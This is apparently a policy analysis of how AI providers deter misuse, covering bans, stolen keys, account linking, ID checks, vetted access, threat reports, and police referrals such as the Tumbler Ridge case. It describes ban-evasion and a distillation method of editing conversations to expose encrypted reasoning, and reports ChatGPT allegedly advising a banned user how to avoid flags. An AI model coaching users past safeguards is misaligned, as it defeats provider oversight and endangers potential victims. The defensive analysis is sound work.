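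Unlike a fresh account, a stolen one has a history that can make misuse stand out. If a hotel's booking assistant suddenly starts testing government websites for weaknesses, the change is conspicuous even if no single request is. But the activist's requests were mixed with those of the keys' owners, and an attacker's requests are harder to notice when the owner already sends thousands of varied ones. Investigators who trace the requests also reach the victim first and have to establish that a thief was involved before looking for him. Kirk warns that crimes committed through stolen accounts are much harder to trace to their source. Stealing a key is itself a crime, so it may increase the thief's penalty if he is caught, but it also makes the police less likely to catch him.

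### What underground prices can and cannot show

If bans were making access scarce, the price of a replacement account should rise. Mitchell reports that, according to Google's September 2026 research, average underground prices for AI-related accounts, including access to Gemini, Claude and coding tools, more than doubled during the year. An attacker who buys replacement accounts would then spend more than twice as much on them for each successful attack.

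The reported evidence suggests that demand is the main cause of this trade. Mitchell attributes the trade to the cost of premium models and computing power, and says demand for these credentials has risen sharply. He does not mention bans as a cause. *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*, a National CIO Review article on the same research, also says that attackers steal access when buying it is too expensive. Thieves now also search the files where coding assistants store keys, as one would expect if higher prices were drawing in more suppliers.

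Bans could still have contributed to the rise in the average price. Anthropic's bans rose steeply in the first half of 2026, and presumably at least some of the people who lost accounts looked for replacements. Bans reduce the number of accounts for sale, which raises prices, but they also make each account less likely to last, which lowers what buyers will pay. The average can also rise if sellers offer more premium accounts and fewer basic ones.

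Better data could separate these explanations. If bans were the main cause, prices should jump after a large wave of bans, mostly for accounts with the provider that imposed them, and sales should fall. If demand were the main cause, prices and sales should rise together. The most useful measure would be the price of a day's working access, which reflects how long accounts survive, but the published average does not provide it.

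If bans pushed prices up by causing a shortage, fewer attackers would have access. But prices can also rise because attackers have more to gain from access and will pay more for it, and in that case more of them can end up with access than before.

The doubling is also compatible with the steep discounts that Kirk found. As long as working accounts sell far below the official price, an attacker can lose several and still pay less than an honest customer. For example, if a subscription costs $200 a month and the price of a stolen one doubles from $20 to $40, the stolen one is still 80% cheaper, and an attacker could go through five in a month for the price of one official subscription. Some of the cheapest offers are probably fakes, like the supposed Claude access that was really another model, so advertised prices may understate what reliable access costs.

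## Linking accounts and checking identity so that a ban lasts

A banned attacker can return with a new account if nothing connects it to the old one. A provider can look for that connection in details such as payment cards and network addresses, or it can ask users to prove who they are. Both methods raise the replacement cost c, because each time the attacker returns he must also replace his card and device, or find someone else's passport.

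### From shared signals to a cluster

A provider can link accounts by building a graph in which each account is a point and a line joins any two accounts that share a signal. The main signals are payment details, network addresses, devices and behaviour, such as working hours or an instruction repeated word for word. Rare signals are stronger evidence than common ones. Two accounts that pay with the same card probably have the same owner, while two on the same mobile network are probably strangers. The provider removes the weak lines and treats each group of accounts that remain connected as having one operator.

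The provider can then treat the cluster as one account. Under a ten-strike rule, the ten pooled accounts in the earlier example would probably all have survived 1,000 requests. If the provider adds up strikes across the cluster, it reaches the tenth after 200 requests on average and closes all ten accounts at once. Linking also restores the stable identifier that Brown and colleagues' detector requires.

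Closing all of an attacker's linked accounts at once makes it expensive to rotate among them. Suppose he rotates among ten $20 accounts, and each request has a 1% chance of detection and a 5% chance of success. If each detection closes one account, he spends an average of $4 on accounts per success. If it closes all ten, he spends $40. He can get back to $4 by holding only one account at a time, so the provider also has to recognise his next account when it appears. If that forces him to spend another $30 per account on a new card, device and connection, the cost of each account, c, rises from $20 to $50 and each success costs $10.

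Anthropic describes a similar practice for proxy services. It looks for irregular activity in account metadata and tries to attribute proxy accounts to an organisation, so that it can act against all of them instead of banning them one by one. In the dating-app case, it banned the studio's throwaway organisations and the accounts that the studio's employees held directly. The studio had already varied the code of its apps so that app stores' similarity checks would not link them.

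Attribution takes time, and the accounts may keep working in the meantime. It can also be incomplete. Alibaba's operators still had a second pool of accounts after Anthropic banned the first, presumably because Anthropic had not yet linked the two or was not ready to close both.

Google Threat Intelligence Group advises providers to analyse network data associated with API aggregators, programs that put many API keys behind a single address. Requests from supposedly unrelated accounts may come from the same servers when they pass through an aggregator. But companies also use aggregators to manage their own keys, so this traffic justifies an investigation but doesn't prove resale. Google says such data helps it disrupt misuse, but doesn't report how often the data links accounts incorrectly.

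### When innocent people share the signal

Suppose an attacker runs 20 accounts from a university network that 2,000 innocent users share. If the provider banned every account on the network, only about 1% of its bans would be correct. Suppose all 20 accounts also use an unusual software setup that 1% of the innocent users have. Requiring both signals leaves 20 malicious accounts and 20 innocent ones. A third signal, such as an identical long instruction, might separate them, but only if it is independent of the other two. Students who use university laptops and paste in the same prompt from a teacher would match on all three.

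Mistakes also accumulate as a cluster grows. Connecting 273 accounts, the number Anthropic attributed to Zhipu, takes at least 272 links. If each link had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 93%. A single wrong link to an employee's account could also pull the employee's entire company into the cluster.

Some signals indicate only that a user values privacy. In May 2026 Anthropic found a researcher outside the United States using Claude for work on highly pathogenic bird flu. The researcher connected through a rented American server and had an automatically generated username from a privacy-focused email service, as a journalist protecting a source might.

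Resellers create another risk, because the people whose data passes through an account may not know that the account exists. Xiaomi replayed its users' conversations through Claude, including the names, contact details and company data of hundreds of people. If a provider linked accounts by the names or code in their requests, it could connect Xiaomi's accounts to legitimate Claude accounts belonging to some of these people.

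### Why linking cannot count people

The computer scientist John Douceur explained the underlying problem in *The Sybil Attack* (2002). In a Sybil attack, one party presents itself as many. Douceur was writing about computer networks with no central operator. Such a network might keep copies of a file on several machines in case one fails or its owner cheats, but the copies offer little protection if one person secretly owns all the machines.

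In his model, a computer's only information about the others comes from the messages they send. To test whether two identities are two machines, it can simultaneously give each one a task that would fully occupy an ordinary machine. An attacker whose machine is ρ times as powerful as the weakest honest participant's can still pass as ρ machines, rounded down. If the tests take place at different times, the attacker can pass them one after another and present any number of identities.

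Letting existing members vouch for newcomers does not solve the problem either. If each newcomer needs q members to vouch for them, an attacker who controls q accepted identities can admit any number of others. Douceur concluded that without a trusted authority to certify identities, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions about how equal the participants' resources are and how closely they coordinate.

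An AI provider controls its accounts centrally but knows its users mainly through what they send. Its sign-up tests, such as puzzles and codes sent to a phone, are taken one at a time, so one person can keep passing them to open more accounts. The tests make each account more expensive but don't limit how many he can have. Linking accounts has the same weakness. A shared payment card is evidence that two accounts belong together, but two accounts with no shared signal may still belong to one person who paid for separate cards, devices and connections.

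Douceur's solution is an authority that certifies that different identities belong to different people. Governments come close to this when they issue passports and identity cards, and AI providers increasingly rely on those documents.

### Who has to show identification

Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says users may have to verify their identity to use certain capabilities, during routine integrity checks, or for other safety and compliance reasons. Anthropic also requires some accounts to verify after signs of abuse, such as resale or use from an unsupported country. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* describes checks that unlock particular models and features. OpenAI's vetted-access programme for cyber work, now called Daybreak, has its own application process.

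| Check | When it applies | What the provider examines | What failure means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, identity or business | Certain capabilities, routine checks or signs of abuse | Physical photo ID and possibly a live selfie; for a business, also its name, address and registration number | Several attempts, then a help form; a ban if the check followed signs of abuse |
| OpenAI, API organisation | Before use of certain models or features | Physical photo ID and possibly a selfie, business records, or both | The user keeps existing access; staff cannot override the result |
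| OpenAI, Daybreak for individuals | On application | Identity, intended use and account security | Ordinary access only |
| OpenAI, Daybreak for organisations | On application | The organisation, its security skills and its planned work | Ordinary access only |

How well an identity check deters attackers depends most on what they lose by failing it. An attacker who fails OpenAI's organisation check can keep using the models he already had, so the check protects only what requires verification. An attacker who fails Anthropic's check, which follows signs of abuse, risks losing the whole account. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says that OpenAI also occasionally asks ordinary users for identification to confirm that they are eligible, and that it makes no exceptions.

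An identity check is a useful response to a weak link between accounts, because most innocent users can pass it. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, in the edition for individuals only, says the process typically takes less than five minutes. If Anthropic asked everyone on the university network to verify, the 2,000 innocent users would spend at most about 167 hours in total, and most would keep their accounts. But if 2% had no acceptable document, 40 innocent people would be banned, twice the number of the attacker's accounts (20).

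An identity check makes a later ban last only if the provider prevents the same person from verifying again. According to its help page, OpenAI lets each individual verify only one account or organisation, and repeated attempts may lead to blocked access. The company's original rule was looser. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reported that each ID could verify one organisation every 90 days, or about four a year. Anthropic's page mentions no such limit.

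### What a costlier identity does to the price of misuse

If a replacement account still costs $20 but the attacker also has to pay $480 to use someone else's identity, c is $500. With a 1% chance of a ban and a 5% success rate, the account cost per success is then 500 × 0.01 / 0.05 = $100, compared with $4 before.

| Chance of a ban per request | Cost per success at c = $20 | Cost per success at c = $500 |
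|---|---|---|
| 1% | $4 | $100 |
| 5% | $20 | $500 |
| 20% | $80 | $2,000 |

An attacker with $30,000 to spend could buy 300 successes at $100 each, but only 15 at $2,000. If he has a universal jailbreak, almost every request succeeds, and with a 1% chance of a ban, each success costs $5.

These figures apply only if each identity is used for one account. Under the old 90-day rule, an attacker could have used the same ID for four accounts a year, which would have brought the average cost to $140 per account and $28 per success. The figures also apply only if he has no cheaper way in. If he can reach a good enough model from an unverified account, or steal a verified customer's API key, the check barely changes his costs.

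Identity checks are a bigger obstacle for someone running a pool of accounts than for someone who needs only one. Five thousand accounts, about the size of Alibaba's first pool, would cost $2.5 million at $500 each, compared with $100,000 at $20 each. A large company could afford that, but it would also have to find 5,000 people willing to lend their identities, any of whom might reveal the scheme.

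### Giving new accounts less

A provider can also let anyone join but restrict new accounts until they have a track record. A banned user's replacement account is then less useful than the one it replaces.

Suppose new accounts are on probation for 30 days, during which they can send 20 requests a day, and can send 1,000 a day after that. An attacker who loses his only account has to wait a month before he can use a new one fully. An organised attacker can avoid that wait by opening an account every day, so that after the first month one reaches the higher limit each day. He has to keep 30 accounts in waiting, and if each costs another $20 to maintain for the month, c doubles to $40, which is a modest added expense for him.

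Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a limit that applied to new accounts first. When Claude reasons before answering, its API returns the reasoning in encrypted "thinking blocks", which customers send back with their next message so that Claude can continue. By editing the conversation before a block, a distiller could get Claude to decrypt and print the reasoning. API accounts created on or after August 31, 2026 cannot make such edits with Claude Fable 5.1 and several other models. Anthropic started with new accounts because it saw the highest concentration of distillation-related abuse among them.

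The rule also affects honest newcomers whose software shortens long conversations or changes tools partway through. They have to adapt their software or discard the affected reasoning, which can make Claude use many more tokens. Because the rule depends on the date an account was created, good behaviour does not lift it. The rule also makes older accounts more valuable to a distiller, who could buy one or steal its key. On Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic removed that advantage by applying the rule to all API accounts.

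Under a related change, a banned attacker loses some of his earlier work along with his account. On some recent models, only the account that created a thinking block, or a linked account such as another in the same organisation, can read it. Anthropic says this makes it harder for distillers to move harvested transcripts to new accounts after a ban.

### Vetted access as something to lose

Restrictions on newcomers give people a reason to keep an old account. Vetted access gives them a stronger one, because approved users get capabilities they cannot otherwise get on the service. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced the company's vetted access programme in February. It gives the example of a request to "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone fixing the code or planning to exploit it. The wording alone does not show which, so the programme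 also uses information about the person asking.

Anthropic came to a similar conclusion about biology, and now argues that trusted-user programmes are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities. In two of its cases, researchers used Claude to study and redesign toxins that could serve as medicines or as weapons. Its classifiers let most of the work through by design, because they are meant to keep novices from making known weapons and cannot reliably identify an expert's intent.

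OpenAI and Anthropic initially opened their strongest cyber tools to very different numbers of people. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, while Anthropic was giving only about 40 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI also added tiers for users willing to do more to prove that they were defenders, and the top tier offered a specialised model, GPT-5.4-Cyber.

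In August, OpenAI split the programme, by then part of Daybreak, into two tiers called Blue and Red, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026). Individuals can apply only for Blue, where models such as GPT-6 Sol refuse less security work. Red is for approved organisations and also covers stronger models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI considers each applicant's identity, intended use and ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely, and a commercial contract does not guarantee approval.

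An approved account would be valuable to a thief. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individual members must sign in with a passkey stored on a physical security key. Such a passkey is much harder to phish or copy than a password. OpenAI has moved the deadline from September 1 to October 1, 2026. Members whose accounts no longer have a qualifying key can lose access, and must then verify their identity again and reapply. A member could still sign in and run requests for someone else, so Daybreak's rules forbid resale and proxying.

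The effect is like a deposit that a user forfeits for misconduct. Suppose approved access is worth $5,000 a year to a security consultant, and each harmful request carries a 1% chance of losing it for a year. The expected loss is $50 per request, compared with 20 cents for someone using a $20 throwaway account. Organisations also face a contractual risk, because OpenAI's access agreement incorporates the answers and attestations in their applications.

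Someone who seeks approval only to misuse it once doesn't care about keeping it, but he may have given the provider his real name. The earlier estimate put legal risk at $10 per ban, assuming one prosecution for every 10,000 bans. If a verified name raised the prosecution rate to one in 100, the legal risk would be $1,000 per ban.

Honest users can lose approved status too, so appeals matter more as that status becomes more valuable. OpenAI admits that it removed some individuals' Blue access after correcting a technical issue in its own verification process, and it told them to reapply with no guarantee of approval. *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, a post on the company's forum, describes a user who had been approved for more than a month, lost access through the error and then failed the new check. Support staff told him they could not restore the earlier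 result. This is one user's account, but it fits OpenAI's published rule that support cannot override a verification decision.

### Fake papers, missing papers and stolen papers

The $500 price depends on documents being hard to fake. In February 2024 the news site 404 Media reported that it had passed a cryptocurrency exchange's identity check using an image of a fake ID from a website that charged $15. If an AI provider's check were as easy to pass, c would be $35 and the cost per success only $7. OpenAI and Anthropic reject scans and screenshots and may ask for a selfie, which should stop the simplest forgeries but does not stop an attacker from paying a real person to complete the check.

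Business checks have a similar weakness. Anthropic says MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, set up a proxy service through a shell company that had no obvious links to MiniMax and did not disclose its ownership. A registration number can show that a company exists, but not necessarily who controls it.

Strict checks also exclude people who have done nothing wrong. The World Bank estimated in 2022 that about 850 million people have no official identification. Others have documents that the companies will not accept. Both companies reject digital IDs and expired documents, and OpenAI takes only IDs from countries and territories on its list. Limiting checks to the most dangerous capabilities reduces the harm, because people without an accepted ID can still use the rest of the service. But it does not help people who must verify their identity because a company mistakenly linked their account to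 another, and who will lose the account if they have no accepted ID.

People with valid ID may have good reasons to withhold it. A dissident or a patient with a stigmatised illness may speak to an AI model more freely if the company does not know their name. The verification company Persona stores ID images and selfies for Anthropic, which says it uses the data only to confirm identity and meet its legal and safety obligations. But Anthropic can view the records when necessary, for instance to review an appeal, and may have to disclose them if it receives a valid legal demand.

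Outsourcing the check also gives thieves another target. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that an attack on a customer-service contractor might have exposed the ID photos of about 70,000 users, many of whom had sent them to appeal decisions about their age. Victims cannot change their faces the way they can change a stolen password. Deleting the images soon after a check would reduce the danger, but someone still has to keep at least a coded record of a banned person's document or face to stop that person from verifying again.

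### Proving that someone is one person without naming him

*Personhood credentials* (2024), by Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues, proposes a way to reduce this conflict. An issuer, such as a government, would check that an applicant is a real person who does not already have one of its credentials. The person could then prove to an online service that he holds a valid credential without revealing which one or who he is.

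Each service would see a different, unrelated pseudonym for the same person. If he returned to a provider that had banned him, he would have the same pseudonym as before, so the provider could turn him away. Even if the companies and the issuer pooled their records, they could not use the credential to trace what he did. The issuer is the trusted authority that Douceur's result requires, but it does not learn anything about how people use their credentials.

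The privacy that makes the proposal attractive also limits the consequences for an attacker. A provider could not use the credential to warn other companies about him or to give the police his name. People could still sell or lend their credentials, and if there were several issuers, one person might get a credential from each. Issuers would also have to replace lost credentials without letting people collect extras. Anyone who could not meet an issuer's requirements would be excluded, much as people without passports are now.

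World ID, one existing system of this kind, was co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. It scans people's irises to check that they have not enrolled before, and gives each app a separate identifier for the same person. Regulators in Spain and Hong Kong ordered it to stop collecting scans in 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic still ask for a physical document, and their verification pages do not offer personhood credentials as an alternative.

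## Publishing campaigns and passing cases to other companies and the police

A banned user normally loses only an account. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), most of the company's enforcement actions, "including bans for violence, happen directly between OpenAI and the user". If nobody else learns what the user did, he can keep his customers and use other AI services, and the police have no reason to look for him. The provider has to tell someone else about the misuse if he is to face further consequences.

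### What a threat-intelligence report contains

A threat-intelligence report is a provider's published account of misuse campaigns it has found and disrupted. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) follows a common format. It begins most cases with the actor and the action OpenAI took, usually a ban. It then describes how the operation worked and what the model produced for it, and ends by assessing the impact.

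One case is a romance scam, very likely run from Cambodia, that used a cluster of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer's account. The scammers advertised a dating agency called Klub Romantis to Indonesian men interested in things like golf and yachts. A chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist sent the men to Telegram, where staff and automated replies pressed them to pay for a series of "tasks". OpenAI could describe the business in detail because the scammers also used ChatGPT for office work. Some users gave their occupation as scammer when asking for tax advice. The scammers' daily reports gave each victim a "kill" value, the amount they hoped to extract at the end.

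The scammers' messages suggest that they dealt with hundreds of targets at a time and took in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this, and scam workers may exaggerate to please their supervisors. A provider sees what people type into its model but usually not what happens afterwards. Outside evidence can help, as in another case where fake law firms offered to recover money for fraud victims, and the FBI and at least one impersonated firm had issued their own warnings about the scam.

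Influence operations post publicly, so a provider can at least count the reactions. OpenAI linked one group of accounts to Rybar, a Russian social media network. Some of the posts the group generated drew tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch drew almost none. OpenAI concluded that the popularity of the social media accounts that published the posts probably mattered more to their reach than the use of AI.

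OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) shows how a provider tries to work out who is behind an account. The operators in one cluster wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese, asked for comments in the voices of ordinary Americans and hid their location with VPNs. They also had ChatGPT edit work reports that described their aims and methods. OpenAI judged that the operators were probably a social media team at a private company working for provincial governments in China. Prompts in a second cluster used terms associated with China's public security system, but OpenAI could not establish which institution the operators worked for. It put that second operation in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale, which ranks influence operations by how far they spread.

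OpenAI had a stake in both cases. The first cluster blamed data centres for higher electricity prices, and OpenAI depends on data centres. OpenAI connected the second cluster to X accounts that said ChatGPT had leaked their data, a claim it calls entirely false. Its evidence was that these accounts repeatedly amplified the cluster's posts, and that accounts from both groups quoted the same post by a stranger within a few hours. Readers can check the posts but not the account records behind the attribution.

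Anthropic writes its reports more for security teams. It gives actors labels, such as GTG-20006 for a Russian espionage operation, and publishes aliases, malware names and other technical details that defenders can look for in their own systems. It also tries to assess how much AI added to the speed, scale and depth of an attack. Google organises its reports more by technique and draws on its investigations of attacks on other companies. All three companies choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says it picks the most notable and novel cases rather than typical misuse, so they cannot show how common misuse is.

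Publishing technical details is meant to force attackers to rebuild their tools, but GTG-20006 had automated that work. Its AI agents checked whether security products recognised its malware and, if so, rewrote the malware until it went undetected. A published description of such malware may be useful only briefly, though information about the group's targets and methods should stay useful for longer.

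### What being named costs an attacker

State services seem to lose little when an AI provider acts against them. A ChatGPT user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user later asked ChatGPT to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without it. The wider effort apparently involved at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on local computers.

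OpenAI's February report also noted online harassment of the Chinese dissident Li Ying, known as Teacher Li. In June, the company described a different cluster whose operators had asked ChatGPT for insults about him. These operators were already planning for exposure, and one of their work reports, on Facebook, recommended creating backup accounts and keeping the accounts' activities separate.

The Russian operation is a similar case. Anthropic's attribution is consistent with public reporting that links GTG-20006 to Midnight Blizzard, which Western governments have long tied to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Years of publicity did not stop the group from targeting more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Publicity can still help victims, however. The hackers compromised at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi, and a hotel that reads about the method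 can check its own network.

A criminal can drop an exposed alias, but may lose a valuable reputation with it. One suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters used at least three aliases (MeowSHA, frkoo and blazespider) and ran an online shop for stolen payment-card records. Buyers cannot sue a seller of stolen cards who cheats them, so they have to rely on the seller's reputation. A seller who takes a new name has to earn trust again as a newcomer, which Friedman and Resnick call paying dues. Someone who never deals with customers under an alias loses little by dropping it, and a seller may even gain from publicity that confirms the stolen goods are real. Being identified would be much worse for a criminal than having an alias exposed. The suspected affiliate had exposed a server's address and access tokens for several Telegram bots, which could help the police more than an alias would.

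OpenAI banned accounts that drafted emails in the name of Nimbus Hub Consulting, supposedly a Hong Kong company, although the operators wrote in the characters normally used in mainland China. Publishing the name of a front company like this can warn people who received its emails, but the operators can easily invent another.

A real company has more to lose, including customers, investors and access to foreign suppliers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of illicit distillation. Its September report covered seven. Exposure should have been especially awkward for Moonshot, which allegedly passed off Claude's answers as its own model's. Yet Anthropic attributed millions more exchanges to Moonshot between May and July. If that attribution is right, being named did not stop the company.

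One reason may be that naming a company only works if someone else reacts. Moonshot's customers may care more about the price and quality of the answers than about where they came from, and they may discount an accusation from a competitor. Only governments can impose sanctions, and these do not always change behaviour either. The United States put Zhipu on its export blacklist in January 2025, more than a year before the distillation campaign that Anthropic attributes to the company.

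### What providers tell one another

A ban by one company does not close the attacker's accounts with another. OpenAI says it may ban a user's other accounts and try to stop him from opening new ones, but this applies only to its own services. OpenAI notes in its February report that attackers may use different companies' models at different stages of an operation, so each provider may see only part of it.

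Publishing reports is a slow way to share evidence, but anyone can use them. They can help one provider recognise people another has banned, as when OpenAI linked an operation exposed by Anthropic to the people behind A2Z. Providers can also share information privately. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced that its members had agreed to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and capabilities of concern.

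Signals are easiest to share when they describe an operation without identifying a customer, such as a malicious web address or an instruction repeated across thousands of requests. Another provider can search its own records for these signals and make its own decision. A shared list of banned people would do more to stop attackers from switching services, but it would also spread mistakes. If four other companies had copied the bans on 42,000 users that Anthropic reversed in early 2026, there would have been 210,000 bans to undo, and each user would have had to file five appeals.

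Companies also face less legal risk when they share technical signals than when they share names. Competitors who jointly refuse to serve someone can face claims under competition law, and privacy laws restrict what they may reveal about customers. The US Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act in 2015 to protect companies that share signs of cyberattacks, provided they first remove personal information unrelated to the threat. The Act is much better suited to sharing malicious web addresses than suspicions about people. Its protection was temporary and lapsed for six weeks in autumn 2025.

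The US Stored Communications Act limits when communications services may disclose what their users write, with an exception for emergencies. CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that a federal judge found in December that OpenAI had not shown that the act applies to ChatGPT. The ruling concerned whether court records should stay sealed, so it did not settle whether the act covers chatbots in general. Under its policy on government requests, OpenAI (2026) discloses user data only under valid legal process, or if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury.

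### Lawsuits and arrests

A provider can sue attackers before it knows who they are. In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unnamed people over a scheme that used stolen customer credentials to access its Azure OpenAI service. Microsoft says the group, which it calls Storm-2139, altered the service's capabilities and resold access to others, who used it to make harmful content such as sexual images of celebrities.

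The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website that was central to the scheme. After the court papers became public, members of the group tried to guess one another's identities, and some emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame other members. In February 2025, Microsoft named four people, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It said it had also identified two people in the United States but was withholding their names to protect possible criminal investigations.

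The lawsuit took away a shared tool, gave members a reason to distrust one another and attached real names to some of the aliases, which bans could not do. But it was slower and more expensive than closing an account, and a US court has little power over a defendant in Iran. A provider is unlikely to sue over a single user.

A report to the police can have consequences for an individual much sooner. In 2026, OpenAI told the FBI about Darren Zhou, a 25-year-old former Goldman Sachs analyst in Florida whose ChatGPT messages described plans to rape and murder his former girlfriend. Super Express' *25-latek planował zabójstwo byłej partnerki. Jego rozmowy z ChatGPT trafiły do FBI* reports that in May, federal agents gave the county sheriff's office two months of his messages. Officers checked on the woman, whom Zhou had also been harassing directly, and her evidence helped lead to his arrest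 that month.

On August 13 Zhou pleaded guilty to three charges, including aggravated stalking and making written death threats, which together carried up to 25 years in prison. 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese summary of *USA Today*'s reporting, reports that he received eight years' probation under a plea deal that left him without a felony conviction. The judge accepted the deal because the former girlfriend had agreed to it. His lawyer said he had no criminal record and had never owned a gun, although Zhou had told ChatGPT he had bought several.

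These consequences were far more serious than a ban, but they depended on evidence from outside ChatGPT. The woman could confirm the harassment and had kept screenshots. It is unclear how quickly the report reached the people who could protect her. According to 박 (2026), in *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*, Zhou wrote in March that he would kill her by the end of the month, but local police did not receive the messages until May.

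### The Tumbler Ridge case

OpenAI banned Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account eight months before she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that an automated system flagged the account in June 2025 and that human reviewers considered both a ban and a referral to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that its rule required for a referral. According to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026), the company is cautious because an unannounced police visit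 can be distressing and referrals raise privacy concerns. Vennavally-Rao, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, writes in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (2026) that some of the safety staff wanted to alert the police.

Van Rootselaar used ChatGPT through a second account after the ban. OpenAI had a system for recognising banned users who came back, but the company discovered the second account only after her name became public. It then gave the account to the police.

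The magazine *Mother Jones* later reviewed large parts of both accounts. According to Vennavally-Rao, it found that the account holder had used her second account to tell ChatGPT about the ban. ChatGPT reportedly explained why the first account had been flagged and suggested how to avoid another flag. When ChatGPT refused a request, she sometimes got an answer by repeating the request or changing it slightly.

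A provider usually has to infer from a payment card or network address that a banned user has returned. In this case, if the magazine's account is right, the user said so in the chat. The repeated requests after refusals were another warning sign that a strike system could have counted. OpenAI has not answered the magazine's question about whether its systems ever flagged the second account.

OpenAI's lawyers emphasise how little the records revealed about the attack. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) reports their claims that use of the account fell from an average of about 30 messages a day between January and October 2025 to about three a day from November, and that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. If they are right, a system that treated heavier use as a sign of imminent danger would have rated the danger as lower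 as the attack approached.

### How the rule and the law have changed

OpenAI still refers cases to the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk, but it now accepts weaker evidence of that risk. Reviewers can refer a user who has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have referred the first account under the new criteria. The company began revising the criteria several months before her letter, with advice from mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems.

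The letter followed a meeting that disappointed Canadian ministers. BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police* reports that the justice minister had threatened new legislation unless OpenAI changed its approach quickly. In March, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met the AI minister, Evan Solomon. CKOM reports that Altman agreed to provide a report on the systems OpenAI was developing to identify high-risk offenders. Solomon also said OpenAI would review previously flagged cases under the new criteria, but the company did not specifically confirm this, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*.

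By April, Canada's AI safety institute had access to all of OpenAI's protocols and was preparing a report, Solomon said in meadowlakeNOW's *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). paNOW's *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that the office of British Columbia's privacy commissioner opened an investigation in June after OpenAI did not comply with its request for information, and in September ordered the company to produce it. OpenAI has asked a court to review the order.

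Relatives, survivors, the provincial government and the school district have sued OpenAI in California. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI's withdrawal from mediation for 30 new lawsuits by witnesses (Winnipeg Free Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). By November, OpenAI was asking the court to dismiss 41 suits. The table lists the main disputes.

| Issue | Plaintiffs' position | OpenAI's position |
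|---|---|---|
| Warning the police | Two employees saw a credible threat and recommended contacting Canadian authorities | The case did not meet its threshold, and it had no duty to warn |
| A therapist's duty to protect others | The duty should apply to OpenAI | Neither OpenAI nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist |
| Liability for a defective product | ChatGPT is a product | ChatGPT is a changing online service |
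| Where to hear the case | California, where OpenAI keeps the chat logs and review records | British Columbia, where the witnesses are and whose laws and institutions are involved |

OpenAI also argues that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, covers conversations with chatbots. The therapist argument draws on a 1970s California rule that psychotherapists must take reasonable steps to protect anyone their patients seriously threaten. Therapists know their patients and usually have only a few dozen, whereas OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users and may not know their names. But the plaintiffs can reply that human reviewers had already picked out this user. In a separate suit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI likewise says it had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

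The California court has not yet decided whether OpenAI is liable. The judge scheduled a hearing for December 17 on where the case should be heard. On December 3, she ordered the chat logs released with narrow redactions, including of advice on making weapons. She described ChatGPT's responses to someone who "identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues" as central to the case. To win on negligence, the plaintiffs would generally also have to show that a warning in June 2025 would have changed what happened the following February.

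### When a provider should call the police

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. The company gave no breakdown and, as Rijo notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026), no earlier figure for comparison. OpenAI plans to publish regular reports from early 2027. It will be hard to tell how many referrals involved a real danger until those reports show what the police found.

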